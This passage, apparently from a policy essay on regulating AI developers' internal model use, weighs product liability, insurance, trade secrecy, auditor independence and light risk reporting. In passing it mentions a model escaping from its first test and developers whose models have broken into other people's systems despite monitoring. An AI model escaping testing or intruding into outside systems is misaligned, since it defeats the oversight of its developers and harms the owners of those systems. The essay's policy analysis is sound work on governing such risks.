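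An older case, *Veedfald* (2001), offers some guidance. A Danish hospital authority had made its own fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and a defective batch ruined one. The authority argued in its defence that the fluid had never left its control. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. The Court said the defence mainly covers cases where someone else takes a product out of the manufacturing process, but also covers uses against the producer's intention, such as when the product is unfinished.

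A developer whose staff rely on a model for their daily work therefore can't easily argue that it is unfinished. The developer could argue this more easily if the model escaped from its first test, because nobody had yet put it to its intended use. The company in California could add that it had never used the model in the EU. It would probably avoid liability under the directive even if its precautions were poor, so negligence is the patient's better claim.

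All these laws act only after something has gone wrong, and the victim has to find out whose model was responsible. Compensation also deters a company less if the possible damage is greater than everything it owns. American reactor operators have to carry insurance for this reason. A similar rule for AI developers might add another outside reviewer, because an insurer would want to know what it was covering.

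### Would outside checks do more harm than good?

Developers worry most about their **trade secrets**. Kwon and Casper accept that this concern is legitimate, because a training method can be very expensive to develop and a rival might obtain it through a security breach or a public-records request. But banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already show regulators confidential information. Inspectors could work on the company's premises and take no copies away. They might later join a competitor, but limits on their next job could reduce that risk. Trade secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing everything than against showing it to a few people who must keep it confidential.

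**Safety researchers** might wait longer than anyone else if every use of a model with harmful abilities needed approval, because they have to build flawed models and run dangerous ones to learn how to control them. A regulator could require only notice of small studies in closed environments, and keep approval for models that can reach real systems. Delay in general is a weaker objection now that, as Soares notes, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have all backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safety research could catch up.

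Another danger is that **reviewers depend on the companies they review**. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to report favorably. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, so AI auditors might still make honest mistakes. But the experiment is a good reason not to let companies choose their own auditors, which the White House Accord allows.

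Finally, strict rules might drive **work to other countries**. A company could train a model elsewhere or let only its foreign offices use it. Moving training is slow because it takes skilled staff, a lot of electricity and chips that the United States won't let every country buy. Moving use is far easier, so a law would work better if it covered a company's models wherever they run, not just those inside the country's borders. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a call by leading researchers for an international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks. Without one, a country with strict rules could lose some of its influence over the technology while remaining exposed to the danger.

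### The case for light reporting

These difficulties lead some people to favour simple reports for now. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the same institute as Acharya and Delaney's report, proposes a common standard for California, New York and the EU. Whenever a company started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use was safe. It could generally limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous model, and would send sensitive details, such as threats from its own staff, only to regulators.

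This approach has several advantages. It requires a report when the risk changes rather than on a fixed date, and it costs far less than a licensing system. Nobody yet knows what a good safety audit of a frontier model should contain, so a legislature that mandated a method now might choose the wrong one. Reports would also give officials the experience they need to write better rules later. As far as the public knows, the incidents of 2026 injured nobody, so there may still be time to gain that experience.

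Under light reporting, officials would have to trust what companies tell them. Anthropic's public and private risk reports differed in emphasis, and Australia heard about the Medicare breach months late. A report that nobody can check is most useful when the company is honest and knows what its models are doing. Officials could make light reporting much more reliable by demanding the evidence behind a few randomly chosen reports each year. That would probably be enough for most developers. Relying on these checks is harder to justify for the few developers whose models have already broken into other people's systems, because their own monitoring has failed at least once.
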